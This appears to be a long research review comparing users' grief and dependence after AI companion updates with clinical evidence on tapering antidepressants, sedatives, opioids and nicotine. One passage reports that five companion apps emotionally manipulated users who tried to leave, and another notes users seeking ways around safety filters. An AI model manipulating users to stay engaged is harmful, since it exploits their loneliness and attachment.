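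These users felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suggested that they were more reclusive than most people. De Freitas also reports that in a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. The finding therefore applies to keen users of a dedicated companion app, and probably to a minority of people who use ChatGPT in the same way.

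The second study tested whether users would mourn a companion or just be disappointed, as they might be about any product. The researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist, including their companion, their favourite app, a brand, a car and a pet. Users expected to be about equally disappointed at losing Replika and their favourite app, which both averaged 75 out of 100. But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product. Replika scored 64 for mourning, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75.

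This result is useful because it separates two reactions that look similar in an angry post. One weakness is that people are not always good at predicting their feelings. Another is that Replika's chief executive helped post the survey in the company's official channels, where devoted users were likely to see it.

Even an improvement can make a companion seem like someone else. In their fifth study, De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of AI companions to imagine one of three updates. In one, the companion stayed the same. In another, it became better at understanding emotions and staying on topic. In the third, which was based on the film *Her*, it could talk with thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them.

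| Imagined update | Sense that the companion was no longer the same individual | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better language skills | 46 | 21 |
| In love with hundreds of other users | 57 | 40 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that a perceived change of identity leads to mourning, and their statistical analysis supports that. But the middle row suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because better language skills raised the sense of a changed identity by 27 points and mourning by less than 8. People can apparently accept a rather different companion if it still treats them well, but they mourn much more when the change also damages the relationship. This is encouraging for a provider that needs to make its system safer, because the new version may not have to be identical to the old one.

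Users may also see a change of identity that nobody intended. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that about 22% of the community's discussions of models described a companion's personality drifting while the version stayed the same. The provider may have changed something without saying so, or the replies may vary by chance and an anxious user may look for a pattern in them.

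People who protested against the loss of GPT-4o called its successors "cold" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes in its title that empathy was the difference. The newer models might well be as empathetic as GPT-4o and still disappoint someone who wanted that particular model back.

Some users also seem to feel responsible for the companion. De Freitas argues that AI companions appeal to the instinct to look after others as well as to the need for comfort. Researchers who examined five major companion apps found that all of them used emotional manipulation when a user tried to leave. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" A sudden change could therefore hurt users both because they lose a source of comfort and because they may feel that they have failed to protect someone. De Freitas's argument concerns people who try to leave, so applying it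 to changes made by the provider is a guess, but it would explain why some users talk about rescuing their companions.

### Whether it is over, and who ended it

Two people can react very differently to the same update. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied these differences in five Reddit communities. They used a language model to find 86,551 posts that might concern the end or alteration of a relationship with an AI, and read about 800 of them closely. Some users looked for a technical fix, others grieved as if someone had died, and others left. The researchers found that these reactions depended less on what had technically happened than on how users explained it to themselves.

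Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software. One who had moved to another companion app wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Someone who believes this can also believe that the companion is still intact after an update but held captive by the company. One user described a companion as trapped behind a "Safety Layer". Users who saw it this way blamed the company and often kept trying to get the companion back by searching for ways around a filter or copying old conversations into another system.

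These attempts could go on for a long time. One person kept loading archives of old conversations into a chatbot, but the companion would "glitch, and die again". They knew it wasn't working and described themselves as addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". By contrast, people who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship, accept that it had ended and move on.

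Psychologists call a loss ambiguous when a person can neither confirm nor rule it out, as when a relative goes missing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues apply this idea to AI companions that still answer but no longer seem themselves. The comparison is helpful, although less is at stake when a companion changes. It also points to a problem with safety updates. Adding a filter is milder than closing the service, but it may leave users hoping for longer that the old companion will return, because its name and face remain.

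Users' reactions also depend on who they think is responsible for the change. When they thought the companion itself had chosen to change or to end the relationship, they rarely tried to reverse the decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that people who see a companion as having a will of its own also feel bound to respect its choices, whereas an update by the provider looks like interference.

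People who ended the relationship themselves generally found it easier to move on, even if it hurt. One made strict rules against going back for a last message or looking for a replacement, and stressed that it was important not to face it alone. Another said their companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. They left because they wanted to live that life offline.

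These patterns make sense, but they don't prove that a clear ending helps people recover. Someone who believes they can get a companion back has a reason to post asking for help, while someone who has accepted the loss is more likely to post a reflection on it. People who choose to leave may also have been ready to leave, and a provider can't make its users ready by announcing that the loss is final.

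### When the loss is practical

For people who depend on an AI system to get things done, the harm is lost time, money or independence, like the hour Ruth spent fixing one stiff email. A farewell message from the chatbot would not reduce these losses.

A more lasting problem arises if the user's own skill has faded. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards.

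A fall of six percentage points is worrying, because a missed adenoma can later become a cancer. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The study compared unassisted examinations from before and after the doctors got used to AI, so it did not test what happens when doctors suddenly lose AI for good. Their skill might have recovered with practice.

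*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some of them with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary version of the chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam when the researchers took it away. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students had failed to learn something new, which isn't quite the same as forgetting a skill, but in both cases good work with the AI concealed how badly the person would do without it.

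The harm from a practical loss depends partly on how the user worked with the system long before the change. A programmer who checks every line that a chatbot writes may be slower without it for a week, while one who no longer understands the code may be unable to continue. A provider can't tell the two apart by how often they use the system.

For many ordinary users, a break from AI does little harm and may even help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day, and enforced the breaks by blocking more than thirty assistants. About 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT.

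The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores usually vary), and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. The break had no significant effect on mood or on how long people worked. Two weeks after it ended, the difference in loneliness remained, and participants who had gone without AI for longer felt more competent than the others.

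This is the strongest evidence that losing access to AI is not harmful in itself, but we can learn little from it about a person like Ruth. The participants agreed to stop using their chatbots in return for $40 a week, and knew they would get them back. Anyone who could not manage without one had good reason not to sign up. The time they spent working also doesn't show how much they got done, since someone can work the same eight hours and finish half as many reports.

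### Grief, withdrawal and the return of an old problem

A user who feels terrible after an update may be suffering from several things at once. Grief is sorrow at losing this particular companion. Withdrawal effects, a term from medicine, are new symptoms that come from stopping, such as restlessness in someone who was never restless before. A problem that the chatbot was keeping in check, such as loneliness, may also come back, as an illness does in a relapse.

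Ruth could have all three. She might miss the assistant that used to ask about her husband, which is grief. She might keep picking up her phone in the evening and feel agitated when the new replies don't satisfy her, which would resemble withdrawal. She might also sleep badly again, as she did a year ago. That could be the return of an earlier problem, although grief can keep people awake too.

Of the three, grief has the best evidence. People name the companion they have lost, describe what made it different from others and often reject a replacement. Studies 2 and 5 of the Replika research suggest that this goes beyond ordinary disappointment with a product. Withdrawal is harder to establish. Some users call themselves addicted, and the distress that Do and colleagues measured peaked early and then partly faded, as drug withdrawal often does, but anger and grief can fade too. Zhao and colleagues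 found no significant worsening of mood during two weeks without AI. This is evidence against withdrawal being common among people who use chatbots mainly for work, but it doesn't rule out withdrawal in people who talk to a companion for five hours a day.

The return of an earlier problem is plausible for some users and could be the most dangerous of the three. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. They may have been wrong about what helped them, but a provider should take seriously the possibility that they were right before it removes what they relied on. A returning problem can also look like a new one. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found that people's language expressed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking after they started using AI companions, alongside some apparent benefits.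 So a user who posts about despair after an update may have been in despair before it, and the companion may have been making it worse.

Loneliness, grief and withdrawal need different kinds of help. A replacement chatbot might relieve Ruth's loneliness without doing much for her grief, while a slower change might ease withdrawal but only postpone the loss of a companion she loved. To tell the three apart, researchers would have to question the same people before an update and for months after it, asking about their sleep, mood and loneliness as well as what they missed. Reddit posts can't replace such a study, because people rarely describe in them how they were doing before they had a companion.

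## How do clinicians stop a drug that a patient depends on?

Before taking a patient off a drug, a clinician has to decide whether it still does more good than harm and, if not, how quickly to stop it. The first decision can be easier. An 80-year-old woman whose sedative makes her fall would probably be better off without it, but if she has taken it every night for ten years, stopping it suddenly could give her a seizure.

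### Choosing which drug to stop

Scott, Hilmer and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Inappropriate Polypharmacy*, set out a five-step procedure for deprescribing. They wrote it mainly for older people who take many drugs at once, though they think the same principles apply at any age. The clinician works through these steps with the patient:

1. List every drug the patient takes, including those bought without a prescription, and the reason for each. Ask, without judging, which ones the patient has quietly stopped taking.
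2. Estimate the patient's overall risk of harm from drugs. The number of drugs predicts this best, but age over 80, memory problems and having several prescribers also raise it.
3. Weigh each drug's benefits, now and in the years the patient probably has left, against its harms.
4. Rank the drugs to decide which to stop first.
5. Agree on a plan, stop one drug at a time and watch what happens.

Walter, an invented 82-year-old patient, takes a drug for high blood pressure that makes his ankles swell, a diuretic for the swelling, and potassium because the diuretic lowers it. Scott and colleagues call this a prescribing cascade, and switching the first drug might make the other two unnecessary. Walter also takes a stomach-protecting drug that he started alongside a painkiller he stopped taking years ago. At night he takes lorazepam, a benzodiazepine sedative, which raises his risk of falling.

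Scott and colleagues give three criteria for the ranking: how the drug's harm compares with its benefit, how easily the patient could stop it, and how willing they are to try. For Walter, these criteria conflict. Lorazepam probably does him the most harm, but it is also the hardest to stop and the one he least wants to lose. Scott and colleagues generally suggest starting with the most harmful and least useful drug, but they also see a case for starting with one the patient is happy to give up, because success may make the patient more willing to try stopping the next.

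Stopping one drug at a time makes the result easier to interpret. If Walter gave up three drugs on Monday and felt dizzy on Thursday, nobody would know which one to restart. His doctor should also tell him which symptoms to watch for and what he can do about them himself, and share the plan with his family and his other prescribers.

Clinicians following this procedure don't taper drugs by default. If stopping a drug is unlikely to cause withdrawal symptoms or bring the disease back, they stop it all at once. Walter could probably stop taking his potassium without a taper once he no longer needed the diuretic, but he would need to taper his lorazepam.

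Scott and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies in which older people stopped blood-pressure drugs, sedatives or other psychiatric drugs. With careful selection and monitoring, between 20% and 100% of patients stopped without harm. The range is so wide that a doctor could learn very little about Walter from the average. *A narrative review of evidence to guide deprescribing among older adults* describes a later randomised trial of the five-step procedure in 95 people aged 65 or over. After a year, those whose doctors followed the procedure were taking 1.9 fewer regular medicines on average, while the others were taking 0.1 more. The researchers found no significant harm to survival or health, although a trial this small could easily miss a rare but serious harm.

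### Withdrawal, rebound and relapse

A patient who feels worse after stopping a drug may be having a relapse, or withdrawal effects because the body had adapted to the drug. The patient may also be having rebound, in which the original symptom temporarily returns stronger than it was before treatment. For example, someone who started sleeping pills for mild insomnia may hardly sleep for several nights after stopping them. Rebound is easily mistaken for relapse because the symptom is familiar, even though stopping the drug caused it.

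If a doctor mistakes withdrawal or rebound for relapse, both doctor and patient may conclude that the patient can't live without the drug. *Distinguishing relapse from antidepressant withdrawal* (Horowitz and Taylor, 2022) gives the example of a 52-year-old woman who had taken the antidepressant sertraline for eight years, since her father's death. Her family doctor reduced the dose over several weeks. Once she was taking only a small dose every other day, she became tearful, sleepless and extremely anxious, and the doctor diagnosed a relapse.

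Several details suggest withdrawal rather than relapse. Her symptoms began a few days after a reduction, whereas a relapse more often takes weeks or months to appear. She was also dizzy and unsteady, and when she moved her eyes she felt as though her brain had switched off for a second. Her sleeplessness was new, because she had slept a lot after her father's death. She had also had similar symptoms when she forgot her tablets on weekends away, and they had disappeared within hours of a dose. Horowitz and Taylor recommend returning to a higher dose until she is stable, then reducing it in smaller steps over a longer time.

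They describe withdrawal after a small reduction as rising within days, peaking and then fading, usually within a few weeks. Duration alone is a poor guide, though, because in some people withdrawal lasts for months or years. The time of onset can also be a poor guide, because fluoxetine, another antidepressant, leaves the body so slowly that symptoms may take weeks to start.

A 1998 experiment that Horowitz and Taylor describe gives good evidence that withdrawal symptoms are not caused only by worry about stopping. Researchers secretly gave 242 patients who had recovered from depression a placebo in place of their antidepressant for five to eight days. At least four withdrawal symptoms appeared in 66% of those on paroxetine, 60% of those on sertraline and 14% of those on fluoxetine. In the paroxetine and sertraline groups, the symptoms cleared up after the researchers restored the drug,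 although the patients didn't know when that happened.

Researchers disagree about how often antidepressant withdrawal is severe. *Safe discontinuation of antidepressants in individuals with clinically remitted depressive disorders* (Ostuzzi, Gastaldon and colleagues, 2026) compares two reviews. The older one suggested that about half of people who stop have withdrawal symptoms, and that half of those cases are severe. The newer one estimated that about 31% have symptoms, perhaps half of that due to the expectation of feeling bad (the nocebo effect), and that nearly 3% have severe and prolonged symptoms. The older figure for severity is probably too high because it came from surveys that people chose to answer. But even 3% would be a lot of people, since millions take these drugs.

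Confusing withdrawal with relapse can also distort research. To test whether antidepressants prevent relapse, researchers usually keep some recovered patients on the drug and switch the rest to a placebo. In an influential analysis of 31 such trials, 41% of those who stopped relapsed, against 18% of those who continued. Horowitz and Taylor point out that researchers in these trials withdrew the drug over an average of only five days, and that none of the trials specifically measured withdrawal symptoms. The questionnaires used to detect depression include questions about symptoms such as poor sleep and anxiety, which withdrawal can also cause.

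They conclude that there is no robust evidence that antidepressants prevent relapse. This seems too strong. The same analysis found a similar relative benefit after the first year, when most withdrawal should have ended, although few people relapsed that late. Ostuzzi and colleagues also cite an analysis of 17,828 people in which stopping mainly caused brief physical symptoms, such as dizziness and nausea, without a significant rise in depressive symptoms. Withdrawal probably explains some of the relapses in the older trials, but it is hard to believe that it explains the whole difference. Mistaking a new depression for withdrawal is also dangerous, because the doctor may leave a sick person untreated.

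### Why the last steps should be the smallest

Reducing a dose by the same amount each time, for example from 20 mg to 15, 10, 5 and then nothing, has unequal effects in the brain at each step, even though it is the obvious way to taper.

Many antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. Brain scans can estimate the share of these transporters that a drug blocks, called its occupancy. *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants* (Sørensen, Ruhé and Munkholm, 2021) reviewed 17 brain-scan studies with 294 participants. Occupancy rose steeply at low doses and then levelled off at about 80%, around the lowest dose that doctors usually prescribe. In one brain region, 1 mg of citalopram blocked 16% of the transporters and 5 mg blocked 67%, but 60 mg blocked only 87%. Each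 of those three figures comes from two people, though other antidepressants followed a similar curve.

A simplified version of the curve is:

occupancy = dose ÷ (dose + K)

K is the dose at which the drug blocks half of the transporters. Suppose K is 5 mg, which is what one study found for paroxetine. The example is only an illustration and not a schedule for anyone to follow. At 20 mg, occupancy is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. Reducing the dose by 5 mg at a time then gives:

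| Dose | Occupancy | Fall from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 80% | |
| 15 mg | 75% | 5 points |
| 10 mg | 67% | 8 points |
| 5 mg | 50% | 17 points |
| 0 mg | 0% | 50 points |

The cut from 20 to 15 mg barely changes occupancy, while the cut from 5 mg to nothing removes more of the drug's effect than all the earlier cuts together. A patient could feel fine after the first three cuts and terrible after the fourth. The size of the last cut might be the problem, but it would be easy to conclude that the patient needs at least a little of the drug.

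To lower occupancy by 10 points each time, the doses would be about 20, 11.7, 7.5, 5, 3.3, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.6 mg, and then zero. The cuts shrink from more than 8 mg to about half a milligram. This is called hyperbolic tapering, after the shape of the curve. Mark Horowitz and David Taylor argued for it in *Tapering of SSRI treatment to mitigate withdrawal symptoms* (2019), where they noted that the usual tapers of two to four weeks had shown little benefit over stopping abruptly. Horowitz has a financial interest in the method. He disclosed in a 2022 lecture for clinicians, *Antidepressant Withdrawal and Helping Patients to Stop Safely*, that he had co-founded a digital clinic that offers it.

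Paroxetine isn't sold as a 0.6 mg tablet, so a patient may need drops or specially prepared doses. A simpler rule is to cut the current dose by the same percentage each time. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends this approach and gives halving the dose as an example, according to The Mental Elf's *Stopping antidepressants safely*. With K at 5 mg, repeated halving from 20 mg lowers occupancy by 13 points, then 17, 17 and 13, which is much more even than cutting 5 mg each time. However, halving never reaches zero, so someone still has to decide when the dose is small enough to stop. BJGP Life's *How to safely taper and withdraw from antidepressants* explains that this final dose must be very small to keep the last fall in occupancy no larger than the earlier ones.

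The weak point in the argument is the link between occupancy and how people feel. Sørensen and colleagues found no clear evidence that changes in occupancy correlate with withdrawal symptoms. Most of the studies they reviewed scanned healthy volunteers, often after a single dose or a few days on the drug, whereas patients who struggle to stop have often taken it for years. The formula also doesn't specify how long to wait between steps. If withdrawal depends on how fast the brain readjusts, someone could reduce the dose by the right amount at each step and still taper too fast.

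### What trials of stopping antidepressants found

*Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (2021) reports the ANTLER trial, which tested whether people who felt well could stop long-term antidepressants. It randomly assigned 478 patients of British family doctors either to keep taking their drug or to taper to a placebo over about two months. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group. Most of those tapering took half their usual dose for a month, then that half dose every other day for another month.

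Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. Those who stopped also had more symptoms of anxiety and withdrawal. Gemma Lewis, the lead investigator, emphasised in MDedge's *Relapse risk increased with antidepressant discontinuation* that many patients could still stop safely with a taper. For every 100 people who stopped, about 17 more relapsed than would have if they had continued, and 44 did not relapse.

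ANTLER can't show whether the taper helped, because everyone who stopped their drug tapered. Horowitz and Taylor would also object to the every-other-day dosing in the taper's second month. Half of a dose of sertraline leaves the blood in about 26 hours, so the level swings when patients take it every other day.

A network meta-analysis in The Lancet Psychiatry compared ways of stopping, using 76 trials with 17,379 people who had fully or partly recovered from depression or anxiety. A network meta-analysis combines trials that share at least one treatment, so researchers can estimate how two approaches compare even if no trial tested them against each other. "Slow" tapering meant anything longer than four weeks, and psychological support meant a course of therapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

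| Approach | Risk of relapse relative to stopping abruptly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the usual dose, with support | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.61 |
| Continue the usual dose | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Taper slowly, with support | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Taper fast, with support | 0.52 | 0.27 to 1.01 |
| Continue a reduced dose | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Stop abruptly, with support | 0.73 | 0.30 to 1.78 |
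| Taper slowly, without support | 0.81 | 0.56 to 1.18 |

A figure of 0.52 means about half the risk of relapse. Slow tapering with support did about as well as staying on the drug, but slow tapering alone was not clearly better than stopping abruptly. According to The Mental Elf, even tapers longer than 12 weeks worked only with support. This is evidence against the view that slowness is what matters, but slow tapering alone could still help, since its interval allows for a substantial benefit as well as a small harm.

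The headline result in favour of tapering slowly with therapy is weaker than it looks. Only 5% of participants received psychological support. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar pointed out that between about a quarter and over half of the people who tapered slowly with therapy were still taking antidepressants or had restarted them. Some of the protection credited to the supported taper may therefore have come from the drug. Another psychiatrist, Hamish McAllister-Williams, worried that patients would think stopping carries no risk as long as they do it slowly.

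The analysis also provides little evidence about withdrawal, because few of the trials measured it well. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter on drug safety, reports a separate meta-analysis that found that people who stopped abruptly had no more withdrawal symptoms after a week than people who tapered. That meta-analysis had too little data to judge longer tapers. Supporters of hyperbolic tapering could accept the finding about symptoms, since they also think a two-week taper achieves very little.

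According to Ostuzzi and colleagues, no randomised trial had directly compared hyperbolic with linear tapering as of July 2026. They are running one in Italy, DISCARD, with a planned 150 participants. The linear group reduces the dose by a fixed amount and stops after 4 to 10 weeks. The hyperbolic group reduces the current dose by 20 to 25% every two weeks and stops after 12 to 20 weeks. The researchers will count how many people in each group fail to stop their antidepressant or start taking one again within 16 weeks.

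If the hyperbolic group does better, it will be hard to tell whether the smaller last steps helped or just the extra weeks. Participants in that group aim to reach about a fifth of the minimum effective dose before stopping, or 4 mg for paroxetine. With K at 5 mg, they would still lose 44 percentage points of occupancy at once, compared with 67 in the linear group. A disappointing result would therefore not rule out a benefit from tapering to a lower dose. Participants also know which schedule they are following, so their expectations could affect how they feel.

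A Dutch trial called TEMPO avoids that last problem because neither patients nor doctors know who is on which schedule. According to Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, it compares a conventional two-step reduction with a gradual taper in people taking paroxetine or venlafaxine, two drugs especially likely to cause withdrawal. CTIS's *Trial Examining Methods for Antidepressant Discontinuation (TEMPO)*, the European register entry, gives a planned size of 200 and lists recruitment as finished.

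The most encouraging evidence for very small steps comes from *Outcomes of hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants*. It followed 608 Dutch patients, most of whom had tried and failed to stop before. They used strips of pre-packed doses that shrank slightly every day, and their withdrawal symptoms were limited. But the study had no comparison group and covered only 608 of the 3,956 people who had received the strips. Those who struggled most may have been less likely to fill in a daily questionnaire.

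### Sedatives

Abruptly stopping a benzodiazepine after long use can cause seizures and, rarely, death. Many older people stay on these drugs for years because nobody raises the subject of stopping. The EMPOWER trial, which Tannenbaum, Martin and colleagues published in 2014, tested whether patients would raise it themselves if someone gave them the facts.

The researchers recruited 303 long-term users aged 65 or over through 30 pharmacies in Quebec. They sent a booklet to participants from a randomly chosen half of the pharmacies. It explained the drug's risks, described alternatives, showed a gradual taper in pictures and encouraged people to talk to their doctor or pharmacist before changing anything. After six months, 27% of those who received the booklet had stopped taking the drug, compared with 5% of the others. Another 11% of the booklet group had reduced their dose. Scott and colleagues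 cite the trial as showing a 77% reduction in use, which is far more than the researchers found. They also report that nobody had a withdrawal seizure.

Most people who got the booklet were still taking the drug half a year later. But a booklet is cheap, and this one helped roughly one extra person in five stop a drug that many had taken for years. The trial did not test the taper separately from the information, so either could have been responsible. Many people will probably agree to stop a drug, even one they have relied on for a long time, once they understand why they should.

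In 2025, the American Society of Addiction Medicine and nine other professional societies issued a joint guideline on tapering benzodiazepines. It advises clinicians never to stop the drug abruptly in someone who is likely to be physically dependent on it. They should generally start by reducing the dose by 5 to 10% every two to four weeks, and should not usually go faster than 25% every two weeks. If the patient struggles, clinicians can pause or slow the taper. The guideline also recommends offering cognitive behavioural therapy alongside the taper.

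These limits allow very different speeds. If each reduction is a percentage of the current dose, a patient who cuts 25% every two weeks will get below a tenth of the original dose in about four months. At 10% every four weeks, this takes about 20 months. The guideline relies heavily on clinical experience because few trials have compared speeds, so its limits are better read as cautious starting points than as measured thresholds.

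### Opioids

In 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to avoid raising a patient's daily dose to the equivalent of 90 mg of morphine or more, or to carefully justify doing so. The advice was mainly meant to keep new patients from reaching dangerous doses. But some insurers, pharmacies and state authorities treated 90 mg as a fixed limit for everyone, and some doctors rapidly reduced the doses of patients who had been above it for years, or stopped prescribing to them.

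By April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of serious harm to patients after such sudden changes. It warned of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide, and told doctors not to stop opioids abruptly in people physically dependent on them. It suggested reducing the dose by no more than 10 to 25% every two to four weeks. In the same month, the people who wrote the guideline said that others were misapplying it.

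Agnoli and colleagues (JAMA, 2021) used US insurance and medical records to follow 113,618 people who had been on stable, fairly high doses of opioids for at least a year. They counted people as tapering if their average daily dose fell by at least 15%. Per 100 people followed for a year, there were 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal emergencies after a taper began, compared with 5.5 among people who were not tapering. For mental health crises, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital visit for depression, the figures were 7.6 and 3.3.

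Patients whose doses were reduced faster had more emergencies of both kinds. But a doctor may cut the dose because a patient is drinking, misusing the drug or becoming depressed, and such a patient would have been at higher risk anyway. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for many differences between the groups, though insurance records don't include everything a doctor notices. The records also don't show which patients agreed to the reduction and which had it forced on them.

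Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a taper is safe. The study compared reducing the dose with keeping it stable, so it doesn't suggest that stopping all at once would have been better. The result also suggests that some patients need close attention for months after a reduction. For example, someone may lose their tolerance to opioids during a taper and then overdose on an amount they used to take every day.

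### Smoking

The best evidence against tapering comes from research on smoking. Lindson-Hawley and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 697 smokers in England to quit abruptly or to cut down first. Everyone chose a quit day two weeks away. One group smoked as usual until then, while the other gradually cut their smoking by 75%. Both groups received nicotine replacement and advice from nurses.

Four weeks after the quit day, 49% of the abrupt group were not smoking, compared with 39% of the gradual group. After six months the figures were 22% and 15.5%. People who had said at the start that they preferred to cut down gradually were less likely to succeed with either method, but they too did better with the abrupt one.

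A 2019 Cochrane review by Lindson and colleagues combined 22 trials with 9,219 participants and found that people who cut down first were about as likely to quit smoking as those who stopped at once (relative chance of success 1.01, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.17). So cutting down first is probably no worse in general, but it doesn't seem to be better either.

Tapering may help less with smoking because nicotine withdrawal is unpleasant but rarely dangerous, so there is less for a taper to prevent. Every cigarette smoked during the taper also does some damage and reinforces the habit the smoker is trying to break. Smokers also control their own taper and can buy more cigarettes after a bad day, whereas a pharmacist won't dispense extra lorazepam.

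The smokers in the English trial who stopped abruptly gave up cigarettes in a day but kept getting nicotine from patches and other products. In effect, they quickly stopped the harmful part of what they depended on and slowly reduced the rest. This is often impossible with a drug, because the same molecule causes both the benefit and the harm, but it looks like an excellent approach where the two can be separated.

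### Which features of a taper seem to matter

The case for stopping a drug gradually is strongest when withdrawal can be dangerous, as with benzodiazepines. Nobody would now run a trial that abruptly stopped high doses in long-term users, because it could cause seizures. The case is good but less certain for antidepressants, and weak for cigarettes. A doctor should therefore consider what withdrawal from the particular drug can do before deciding how gradually to stop it.

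Supporting patients may matter as much as reducing the dose slowly. In the antidepressant trials, slow tapering worked clearly better than abrupt stopping only when people also had therapy. That evidence is thin, for the reasons Jauhar gave, but it is plausible because a slower reduction may ease withdrawal but doesn't address the loneliness or insomnia that led someone to take the drug.

A good taper also has to be reversible. The Scottish health service's Right Decisions guidance, *Considerations for reduction and/or stopping an antidepressant*, advises that patients with unbearable withdrawal effects go back to the last dose that didn't cause them, stabilise, and then consider a slower reduction. Doctor and patient can then find a tolerable speed by trying, even if nobody knows the ideal one in advance. This only works if someone is monitoring the patient and can still supply the earlier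 dose. A fixed timetable, like the limits some insurers put on opioids, prevents patients from returning to an earlier dose.

Making the last dose reductions the smallest is reasonable to try, because the brain scans give a good reason for it and the main drawback is inconvenience. But until trials like DISCARD and TEMPO report their results, doctors can't promise patients that it will work. The best length for a taper is also uncertain. A taper of a week or two may be hardly better than none, while a two-year taper keeps the patient on a drug that may be harming them.

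Sometimes the drug is causing too much harm to taper it at all. The Scottish guidance lists serious reactions that may require a doctor to stop an antidepressant rapidly, including serotonin syndrome, a rare and potentially fatal excess of serotonin activity. Withdrawal may then be hard on the patient, and the doctor treats the symptoms as they appear.

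## Does the comparison between drugs and AI systems hold?

The comparison holds better for the precautions doctors take when tapering a drug than for the gradual reduction itself. Like a doctor, an AI provider should change one thing at a time where possible, monitor the effects and be able to reverse the change. But doctors taper sedatives and antidepressants mainly because the body needs time to readjust, and there is little evidence that people adapt to a chatbot in that way.

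### Bodily adaptation and attachment

Suddenly stopping lorazepam can cause a seizure because the brain has been compensating for the drug's calming effect and is left overexcited. Ruth, the widow whose chatbot became more careful, depends on it because she is attached to it, is used to it and has organised her office work around it. Suddenly losing what she relies on could make her miserable, which can be dangerous, but it won't cause a seizure.

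Some users report something like withdrawal. Shen and colleagues analysed Reddit entries and found 38 that described negative emotions when the person couldn't use a chatbot, which was 19% of the entries reporting any symptom of addiction. But this definition of withdrawal is broad enough to include someone grieving for a companion, and perhaps someone annoyed by an outage.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In the study, about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end of each week, they rated how sad they were that the conversations had finished. The ratings rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Drug withdrawal takes hours or days to begin, but participants gave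 these ratings in the same session as their last conversation, so they were probably reacting to the ending itself.

The trial also found a pattern closer to addiction. In 23% of participants, sadness at separation grew while liking for the chatbot fell, and researchers see a similar split between wanting and liking in drug dependence. The pattern was more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot that sought a relationship than among people who debated politics with a more distant one, with about one extra case for every 11 people. These were early signs in a general population, though, and nobody diagnosed the participants with a disorder.

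During the two-week break that Zhao and colleagues studied, loneliness fell most among people who had had a ChatGPT account the longest, and how much time people spent on it each day made no difference. This is some evidence against the drug comparison, because if chatbots worked like drugs, the longest and heaviest users should have had the hardest time. However, loneliness isn't a measure of withdrawal, and most of these people used ChatGPT for work.

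Providers can still learn from doctors to ask whether distress comes from withdrawal, grief or an old problem returning. The main reason for reducing a drug in small steps applies much less well to AI systems. Ruth needs time to find a new evening routine and another way to write emails, but she can do this just as well while the old assistant still works normally. This is a reason to tell her early, but it doesn't show that the assistant should become slightly colder every week.

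### Whether a personality has a dose

A doctor can halve the dose of a drug, but it is less obvious how to halve an AI system's personality. Kirk and colleagues found a way to adjust it by degrees with a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its replies towards a trait. Theirs made Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, seek a relationship with the user through warmth, humour, simulated emotion and personal interest. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthened the effect. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (the most intimate).

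A trait can therefore have a dose, at least for someone with access to the model's internals, such as its provider. But while a higher dose of an antidepressant always blocks more transporters, people's attachment was strongest at a setting of 0.5 and weaker at 1, probably because the most intimate version put them off. If a provider slowly lowered a chatbot's setting from 1 to 0, it would pass through the point at which people became most attached. The typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a setting of about 0.3, so a reduction would start below that peak.

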